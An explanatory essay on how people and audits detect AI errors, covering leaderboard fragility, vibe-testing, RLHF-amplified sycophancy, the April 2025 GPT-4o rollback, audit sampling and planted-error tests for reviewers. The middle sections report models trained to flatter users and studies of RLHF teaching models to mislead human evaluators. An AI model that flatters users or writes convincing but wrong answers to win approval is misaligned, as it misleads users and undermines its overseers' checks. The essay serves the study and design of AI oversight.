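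The incidents also changed Anthropic's view of its own tests. It raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Four incidents could justify changing an overall assessment because Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The incidents were therefore evidence that a clean result on those checks meant less than the company had thought. The manager who trusts a large trial would be in the same position if an error revealed that the trial had left out a whole type of applicant. The manager would know little more about those applicants than the colleague who had only the supplier's estimate.

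### What makes a reaction justified

A justified reaction depends on facts that affect what can be inferred from the error. The manager of the benefit office should be more worried if a "dead" applicant turns up among the first ten decisions than if two turn up in 10,000. Two such cases should also be more worrying if they trace back to one faulty register than if they have nothing in common. If the manager would react the same way regardless of these facts, the reaction is probably due to the vividness of the story.

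By this standard, it can be reasonable to react more strongly to a model's error than to a person's, because the model may repeat it in every similar file. That is a good reason to search for similar refusals, suspend automatic refusals based on the death register and ask the supplier for a fix, but not, by itself, to give all the files back to caseworkers.

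## How do these biases affect the choice between models?

Short trials, demonstrations and votes between answers can all favour the model that makes more errors, if its errors are harder to see. The two causes are chance and missed errors. A longer trial reduces the influence of chance but can make the effect of missed errors worse.

### Fifty test cases

Suppose the manager of the benefit office runs both models on 50 random applications, and experts fully re-examine every decision. On average, model A will make two errors and model B three. But if the models' errors are unrelated, A, the more accurate model, will make fewer errors in only about 59% of such trials. The two will tie in about 17%, and B will make fewer in about 24%.

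Now suppose ordinary caseworkers do the checking and catch 25% of A's errors and 15% of B's, as in the earlier example of the incident log. The table shows how often model B appears to make fewer errors:

| Applications in the trial | Checkers catch every error | Checkers catch 25% of A's errors and 15% of B's |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% (tie 17%) | 28% (tie 48%) |
| 500 | 6% (tie 2%) | 50% (tie 13%) |
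| 10,000 | Practically never | 76% (tie 2%) |

In the last column, the caseworkers find errors in 1% of A's decisions and 0.9% of B's. A small trial is too noisy to show this misleading difference, but a large one usually will. A manager who responds to an unclear result by giving the same caseworkers more files would tend to become more confident in the wrong model. It is better to have experts check fifty files thoroughly than to have caseworkers skim 10,000.

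A trial of 50 also has only about a 1% chance of including one of the month's "dead" applicants, so the manager learns almost nothing from it about absurd errors. A demonstration can instead give these errors too much weight. If model B's supplier has heard about the "dead" applicants, a salesperson can run one of those files through both models in front of the manager. The manager will see accurate results, but only for a kind of file that makes up 0.02% of the work.

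Successful demonstrations aren't very informative either. Model A would get all ten of ten randomly chosen applications right 66% of the time and model B 54% of the time, so a flawless run of ten hardly distinguishes them. A supplier who chooses the applications in advance can produce a flawless run with either model.

### What decides a vote between two answers

People often compare language models by reading two answers to the same request and voting for the better one. Suppose caseworkers vote on the decision letters that models A and B write for the same applicant, without knowing which model wrote which. Both models make the right decision about 90% of the time. When both are right, the vote has to depend on something else, such as how clear or friendly the letter is.

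If voters spot every error, model A wins about 5.8% of the votes on accuracy alone, and model B wins 3.8%. Model B makes up the difference if it wins just over 51% of the other votes. If voters spot errors at the lower rates in the table, model A's accuracy gives it no advantage.

Voters have good reason to care about style, since applicants benefit from a letter they can understand. But if the office chose the model whose wording voters slightly prefer, it would make 200 more wrong decisions a month, and nobody could tell that from the vote totals.

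### How leaderboards turn votes into ranks

Chatbot Arena, a public website created in 2023, ranks language models by such votes. Anyone can enter a request, read answers from two anonymous models and choose one or declare a tie. The site then gives each model a score θ using the *Bradley–Terry model*, a method that statisticians also use to rank sports players:

chance that model i beats model j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

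Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 0.1 raises the higher-scoring model's chance to about 52.5%. The site uses the scores that make the actual votes most likely. Two models can be ranked without being compared directly, because their comparisons with other models link them.

An unexpected result changes a model's score more than an expected one. If a model has a 95% chance of beating an opponent, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it. This is sensible, because the model should win 19 times for every loss. But a few unexpected votes can matter a great deal when the leaders are close.

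In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking of models. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the top two had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

| Source of comparisons | Removals needed to change first place | Share of all comparisons |
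|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose the most influential votes to remove. Removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. Basketball rankings can also change when a few influential games are removed, so careless voters can't be the whole explanation. Choosing the worse of two nearly tied models does little harm. But people are more likely to mistake first place for evidence of a real lead when a ranking has no error bars.

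MT-bench was much more robust, probably partly because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, so the gaps between them may have been larger.

Developers can also take advantage of chance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but they demonstrated the problem simply, by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

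The margins of error on those two scores overlap, so chance could explain the gap. But a company that could choose between them would choose the higher score, 1,069. If a company submitted 27 identical models, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so part of the gain from choosing the best would be genuine, but nobody could tell how much from the published score.

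A developer can also train a model to win votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little.

### Testing a model by feel

Many people distrust published scores and try models for themselves, a practice known as *vibe-testing*. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 mostly technical users. 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. When asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted their work.

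Itzhak and colleagues then built an automated version of this practice. A language model rewrote coding problems as one of four imagined users might phrase them, and other language models judged the answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise, the winner depended on qualities such as clarity and tone.

For an imagined beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 3% of problems in their original wording, 6% after a neutral rewording, and 77% after the rewrite. GPT-5.1 often gave terse solutions to the original problems, while the smaller model explained its answers like a tutor. The advanced developer preferred GPT-5.1 both before and after the rewrite, but by a smaller margin after.

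These results show that the winner can easily change when both answers are usually correct, but they are weaker evidence about real users. The six people who checked the judges' decisions mostly agreed with them on the original problems, but their agreement on the rewritten ones was low and inconclusive.

Vibe-testing has an advantage when people test the cases they care about. If a caseworker at a rural branch tried 50 random rural applications and caught every error, model B would look better than model A only about 2% of the time, compared with 24% for applications from the whole office. But a caseworker who doesn't recognise the mistake in the seasonal income calculation would lose this advantage.

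### Answers that sound right

Confident wording makes errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. They asked crowdworkers to mark answers that contained factual errors, then checked a sample carefully themselves:

| Style | Answers crowdworkers marked as wrong | Answers the researchers marked as wrong |
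|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' figures put the three styles in the reverse order of the researchers'. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the true error rates for normal and assertive answers could be equal, but crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in both. A separate group's ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality score far more than a factual error did.

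The models in that study are old, but newer research has found a similar problem with citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on answers from models that search the web. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters can see at a glance that an answer has sources, but they have to open the sources to learn whether they support it.

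Other voters have been more discerning. In *SciArena* (2025), people compared answers to questions about scientific literature and clearly preferred those with relevant, correctly attributed citations. Longer answers also had a smaller advantage than on Chatbot Arena or Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, although length still had a large effect on which answer won. Voters can spot such a mismatch without checking any facts. The bias towards impressive-looking answers therefore seems to depend on who is voting and how hard the error is to find.

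### When the votes also train the model

Developers use the same kind of comparison to train language models, in a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A bias in people's choices can therefore change how a model behaves, as well as which of two finished models people choose.

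Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the odds of an agreeable answer like this:

odds after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is how much higher the reward model scores agreeing than correcting the user, and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. (This simple form assumes that all agreeable answers get the same score, and all corrections another.)

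Suppose a model wrongly agrees with users 10% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.2. After training, the model will wrongly agree 45% of the time if β, the weight on reward, is 10, and 86% of the time if β is 20. A short trial would probably not detect such a slight preference among raters, but training on it can make wrongly agreeing the model's usual behaviour.

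Training of this kind amplifies a tendency that already exists. If the original model never agreed with a false claim, the trained model wouldn't either. If raters reliably preferred corrections, training would make the model correct false claims more often. Shapira and colleagues found in computer experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this predicted which way the trained model's behaviour would shift.

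Sycophancy is a diffuse fault, because a single supportive reply often looks like kindness, and there is good evidence that people prefer sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

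It's less clear that ordinary RLHF teaches models to hide their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made people approve more of a model's answers without making the answers more accurate. In one test, on questions about long stories, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it.

But a later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The code cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information to answer, and the reward model never received the stories. When the critics fixed these problems and used a newer model in one of the three setups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human feedback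 can create an incentive to mislead.

The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of what normal training does, but they are more relevant to a badly designed review process. If the benefit office trained a model on caseworkers' ratings of refusal letters, and the caseworkers never opened the files, the model could improve its ratings only by writing more convincing letters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

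OpenAI had to withdraw a model after a failure of this kind. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

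OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who had spent a lot of time talking to the model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version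 the next day.

In this case, people noticed a fault that was spread across many answers and didn't show up in the averages. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training, so it was less independent than it seemed. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both the training and the trial. A larger trial with the same measures would only have made the favourable result look more certain, as happens in the benefit office when caseworkers miss most of model B's errors.

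The testers had advantages over someone who tries a model for an afternoon. They were experienced, had talked to the model at length and knew OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Even so, nobody explicitly flagged the fault, sycophancy, in these tests, though some worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. The case is well known because the testers were right, so it can't show how reliable such feelings usually are.

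OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back a release over such testers' concerns even when the numbers look good. Holding back releases will probably delay some good models, but it gives the company time to check whether the testers are right. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred conversations in which the user was mistaken, and counted how often each agreed with the user.

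## How should audits look for both rare severe errors and common small ones?

Auditors need a random sample to estimate how often a system errs, and a separate, targeted search for severe failures too rare to turn up in the sample. They also need to test the overseers, because those who miss errors make a system look better than it is.

### Audits that start from incidents

Many audits begin after something has gone wrong. The benefit office might open a file on each complaint and ask what caused the mistake. Like any incident log, these files would leave out most of model B's rural refusals. They also wouldn't record how many decisions were right, so the office couldn't use them to calculate an error rate.

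*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports how well such audits work, building on an earlier study of 22 incidents in a working system of AI agents. People who looked at what users saw caught about 70% of the incidents, while tests and automatic checks caught almost none. An audit based on past incidents blocked 87% of repeats but prevented no new kinds of failure. A newer automatic checker, also based on past incidents, recognised none of the four incidents held back to test it.

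These are small numbers from one system, but the pattern is plausible because people can only write checks for failures they have thought of. Blocking repeats is still valuable, since the original incidents went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days and the new checker scans for every known pattern daily.

### What 300 clean cases can prove

Suppose auditors draw 300 decisions at random and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n random decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors can look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

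(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an audit finds no errors in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 300 cases, the limit is 1%. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such audits would have found an error.

Model A would almost never pass such an audit, because 300 of its decisions contain about 12 errors on average. The auditors can also apply the rule to one kind of error at a time. If none of the 300 decisions is absurd, they can say that absurd errors affect less than about 1% of decisions, or fewer than 100 a month. The real number is two, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditors would have to check nearly 7,800 of the month's 10,000 files.

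Random samples work much better for common errors. Naito cites research on clinical summaries written by language models, which found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A doctor could easily overlook errors this rare, but 300 random cases would include about four with invented content and ten with omissions. Ten omissions in 300 would put the true rate between roughly 1.6% and 6%, which is imprecise but enough to show a problem.

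### Sampling by group

Reviewers can't see a gap between groups by reading individual files, so auditors have to design the sample to reveal it. In a *stratified audit*, they draw a separate random sample from each group. An ordinary random sample of 300 of model B's decisions would include about 60 rural files and 240 others. The true gap in error rates is 11 percentage points, and this sample would estimate it with a margin of error of about 9 points. Reviewing 150 files from each group would take the same amount of work and reduce the margin to about 6.5 points.

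The auditors then have to correct for having chosen so many rural files. They would find about 28 errors in the 300 files, or 9.4%, although model B's overall error rate is 6%. To recover the overall rate, they weight each group by its share of all applications:

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 3.75% = 6%

Someone still has to choose the groups. Taking 100 files from each of ten groups would mean re-examining 1,000, so an office would probably start with the groups it has some reason to worry about.

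### Searching for severe failures

Auditors can check far fewer files if they look directly for living applicants whom model A has recorded as dead. Suppose the model refuses 40 applications a month because it has recorded the applicant as dead. The auditors could find both mistakes by checking those 40 files rather than 7,800 random ones. They could also write test applications that might provoke the same failure, such as one from a widow whose records are linked to her late husband's.

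Some targeted checks take very little effort. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, recommends running the same input three times and checking whether the passages the system cites exist. A manager who saw one correct answer in a demonstration would not learn whether the system answers consistently or cites real passages.

Auditors need to keep the results of a targeted search separate from those of the random sample. Suppose they find 12 errors in 300 random files, and 60 more in 100 files that applicants had complained about. Pooling the two gives 72 errors in 400 files, or 18%, which is more than four times model A's real error rate. If twice as many people complained the next month, the pooled figure would rise to 26% even though the model hadn't changed.

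Auditors can keep the targeted search from skewing error rates by recording how each file entered the audit and calculating the rates only from the randomly selected files. They can report the targeted search by listing what they found, where they looked and how many files they checked. If they found nothing, they can say only that the places they searched seemed clear.

Auditors can legitimately combine the results in one case. If they check every refusal of a supposedly dead applicant, they know exactly how many of those 40 decisions were wrong. They can add that number to an estimate of the errors in the other 9,960 decisions, based on a random sample of them. This is a stratified audit in which the auditors check one group completely. They couldn't do the same with files chosen on a hunch, because nobody would know what share of the problem those files represented.

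### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can plant known errors among the outputs that people review and directly measure the share they catch. Airports already do this with baggage screeners. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe a system that adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags. The system, which many countries require, gives screeners more threats to find and identifies those who miss too many. Some of the combined images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective, perhaps because screeners learn to recognise the fakes.

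Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose the same for people who oversee AI agents. A reviewer who missed a planted error might get a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. A caseworker evaluated on planted errors would have good reason to learn to recognize them, which may not improve their ability to catch real errors.

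Good planted errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research papers with planted errors, but the first set of errors was so basic that ordinary language models caught them immediately. Making subtler ones involved deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In the benefit office, a refusal with an obvious arithmetic mistake would reveal little about whether caseworkers notice undervalued seasonal income.

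The test also has to include correct outputs, to measure false alarms as well as catches. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two results in a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. Reviewers who catch half of all errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct decisions therefore have a d′ of 1.645. With 100 planted errors and 100 correct outputs, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. A reviewer who caught 50% of the errors in such a test might have a true catch rate from about 31% to 69%, assuming the same rate of false alarms. If an office ranked individual caseworkers on a test of this size, the ranking would mostly reflect luck.

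Planted errors may also make people better reviewers. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more silent defects after learning which ones they had missed, and an office could give the same feedback on planted errors within minutes. Planting also makes errors less rare. Suppose planted errors doubled the share of wrong outputs from 4% to 8%, and the reviewer from the earlier low-prevalence example adjusted optimally. Their catch rate would rise from 28% to 41%, and they would find about 54 more of model A's 400 real errors each month, but they would also wrongly reject about 80 more correct decisions.

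To achieve this, the office would have to plant about 435 files a month and make sure that no planted refusal reached a real applicant. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm only means a second look at a file. But this calculation assumes an ideal reviewer, and Mitchell and colleagues argue for their proposals from earlier research, not from a trial with AI agents.

### Measuring catch rates over time

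A good test result can go out of date. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. After AI assistance was introduced, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The doctors may have been out of practice, but they may also have seen different patients or made less effort. Gan and Gan suggest testing the same people repeatedly, with and without AI, to see whether their own ability is declining.

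Small changes take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%, the office would need about 385 planted errors before the change and another 385 after it. If it planted 100 a month, each measurement would take almost four months, even with every caseworker's results pooled.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest warning signs that are easier to track, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers overruling the system less often. These signs are ambiguous, because reviewers should also overrule a system less often if it has improved. Planted errors can help to distinguish an improved system from less careful review.

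A reviewer may also catch an error but be unable to act on it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to change outcomes, and whether they do change them. The benefit office could follow up the planted errors that caseworkers caught and count how many it would have corrected before a letter went out.

### Blind second review

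In a *blind second review*, another person decides the same file without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Simply adding a second person is less reliable, and didn't reduce errors in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiments. Naito describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those cases in an order that a higher court later threw out.

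A blind review can also give an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose two caseworkers separately review all of model A's decisions for a month. Each catches 100 errors, and 25 of these are the same. The second caseworker caught a quarter of the errors that the first one found. If the second also caught a quarter of all the others, there were about 400 errors in total. Together the two caseworkers found 175, so they both missed about 225. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

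The estimate is too low when both reviewers find the same errors easy to catch. Suppose 100 of the 400 errors are easy and 300 are hard, and each reviewer catches 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each still catches 100 errors, but 52 are now the same. The estimate drops to about 190, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum. Reviewers with different weaknesses would help. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that different language models caught surprisingly different errors, but that all of them might miss some kinds.

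A blind review of a benefit file costs about as much as deciding it the first time, so few offices could afford one for all 10,000 files. Blind review is more realistic for the random sample of 300. That sample contains too few errors for the overlap calculation, but an expert could settle the cases where the two reviewers disagreed, which would give the office a more trustworthy error rate.

### Waymo's freeway ban

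On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the driverless taxi company Waymo to keep its cars off the state's freeways after a few striking failures, even though the system had a very good average. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets but continued to offer rides on ordinary streets.

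In September, Waymo published an analysis of about 271 million driverless miles. Waymo concluded that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

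Given those numbers, the ban can look like an overreaction to a few memorable incidents. One of them became a viral video, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. If Waymo's advantage is as large on freeways as it is overall, every million miles that passengers travelled with human drivers instead would add about three injury crashes.

But the DMV acted on a specific fault, and the average is a poor measure of it. Construction closures make up a small part of all driving, so Waymo's cars could handle them badly every time and still have an excellent overall record. The absence of injuries isn't very reassuring either. Three harmless incursions are compatible with a chance of harm as high as 63% each time, since at that rate all three would still be harmless about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Even that calculation treats the three cars as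 independent, when they had all made the same mistake in the same place.

The fault also persisted after attempts to fix it. In May, Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities to improve how its cars respond to construction zones, and the DMV said the latest incursion happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. A shared fault that returns after a repair is a good reason to act before someone is hurt, and the construction workers at risk had not chosen to ride in a driverless car.

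The order fits this second reading better, because the DMV did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets. Concluding from the incidents that Waymo's cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers would have been an overreaction. The ban may still be broader than necessary, since it also covers freeways without roadworks. To judge that, the DMV would need crash rates for freeways alone. Averages can also hide differences between places, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the institute's overall figure.

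Before Waymo can return, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one road closure in 1,000, for example, Waymo would need to test them on about 3,000 varied closures without an incursion, according to the rule of three. It could run these tests on tracks or in realistic simulations. Another few million ordinary miles would add little evidence, because so few of them pass a closure.

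### What the EU AI Act would bring to light

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits, would surface different kinds of error:

| Provision | Duty | Applies from | Errors it is most likely to surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Providers design systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias | December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, such as benefits; August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products | Errors that a reviewer can recognise in a single case |
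| Article 72 | Providers monitor how their systems perform in use | August 2, 2026 | Diffuse errors, if the monitoring includes random samples by group |
| Article 73 | Providers report serious incidents to the authorities | August 2, 2026 | Severe errors that somebody has noticed and traced to the system |

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The regulation did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* confirms that they apply from August 2026.

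The effect of those two articles is less clear for now. They cover only high-risk systems, and the regulation also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. If the benefit office already uses model A, the supplier could argue that it has no duty to monitor the model or report incidents for several more years.

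When Article 14 does apply, awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since training people about it didn't reduce omission errors in Skitka and colleagues' experiments. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also requires competent overseers, but doesn't specify how organisations should maintain that competence once AI does the routine work. Regular tests with planted errors could be one way to check whether overseers remain competent.

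The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that can help authorities identify harmful patterns. Such a system could work well if several offices reported "dead" applicants and all the cases traced back to one faulty register. It would probably miss model B's rural refusals, because none of them looks like a serious incident on its own.

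Those refusals are more likely to come to light under Article 72, but only if the provider's monitoring plan covers them. A provider that relied on complaints would have the same problem as an office with only an incident file. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by September 2, 2027, and could recommend random samples from each affected group. The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to compare groups. It allows organisations that use AI, as well as those that supply it, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but it doesn't require them to look for bias.

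## Does telling people the accuracy rate change how they rely on the system?

Telling people the accuracy rate does change how they rely on the system, but mainly by changing how often they accept its outputs in general. In the largest experiment, people followed a model more when they heard it was 90% or 95% accurate, and most of this effect disappeared once they learned how it had done on their own cases. Reviewers can't use an overall accuracy rate to identify which outputs are wrong, because the rate is the same for every output. It can help them only indirectly, for instance if they check more carefully after seeing a low rate.

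### Accepting more outputs or accepting the right ones

A remedy can change reviewers' overall reliance, making them more or less willing to accept any output, right or wrong. It can also improve their *discrimination*, the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. The table shows an imaginary reviewer before any remedy and after each of three possible changes. In each case, the reviewer handles 1,000 of model A's decisions, 40 of them wrong, and reverses every decision they reject.

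| Reviewer | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 912 | 48 | 20 | 20 | 68 |
| Accepts more of everything | 950 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Accepts less of everything | 768 | 192 | 8 | 32 | 200 |
| Discriminates better | 941 | 19 | 10 | 30 | 29 |

In the first three rows, the reviewer is equally good at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones (d′ is about 1.6 each time). Accepting more outputs of both kinds still cuts the remaining errors from 68 to 40, although the reviewer catches half as many of the model's mistakes. The office would get the same 40 errors if nobody reviewed anything.

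Schoeffer et al. show more generally, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, that following AI advice more often can raise accuracy even if people get no better at spotting wrong advice. They also show that two remedies can raise accuracy equally while one increases reliance and the other reduces it. To find out whether a remedy helps people tell right advice from wrong, researchers have to report separately how people responded to each.

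### The accuracy people hear about and the accuracy they see

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict, for 40 real speed dates, whether one person would want to see the other again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases, and told others nothing about its accuracy. The figures described four real models, but the researchers chose dates on which all four made the same predictions, so any difference in reliance between the groups came from the stated figure.

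During the first 20 predictions, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the others. Those who had been told 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had been given no figure. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched. Everyone then saw their own score and the model's score, which was always 80%. Over the next 20 predictions, the stated figure accounted for only 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

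After seeing the scores, people in every group agreed with the model more often, including those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. Yin and colleagues think people judged the model's score more against their own than against the accuracy they had been told. They came to this explanation by exploring the data afterwards, but it fits the 2015 forecasting experiments, in which people who were more confident in themselves were less likely to choose the model. If it's right, the benefit office might persuade more caseworkers to use model A by showing them their own error rate beside the model's.

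In a second experiment with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 predictions right. After a score of 55%, it no longer made a detectable difference whether people had been told the model was 60% or 90% accurate. Those told 90% had good reason to disregard that figure, because a 90% accurate model would score 55% or lower on 20 predictions only about once in 17,000 tries. A score of 80% is much weaker evidence, since a 90% accurate model would score that low or lower about 13% of the time. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people and a wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90%), the stated figure still had some effect after a score of 55%.

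Participants in these experiments saw a score but never learned which individual predictions were wrong. The experiments therefore compared two statistics, not a statistic and the experience of seeing an error, and the statistic about participants' own cases had more influence. They don't show whether a stated accuracy rate could reassure a caseworker who has just met an applicant wrongly recorded as dead. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues comes a little closer to testing this, because participants who had just read the tool's error rate did not clearly penalise it for failing on easy diagrams.

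### Explaining what 75% means

People might ignore an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 people who each decided ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the same figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

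Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how much people relied on the system. Participants' final accuracy was 54% with the recommendation alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy. The drop with analogies was about half the typical spread between participants. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so all three groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

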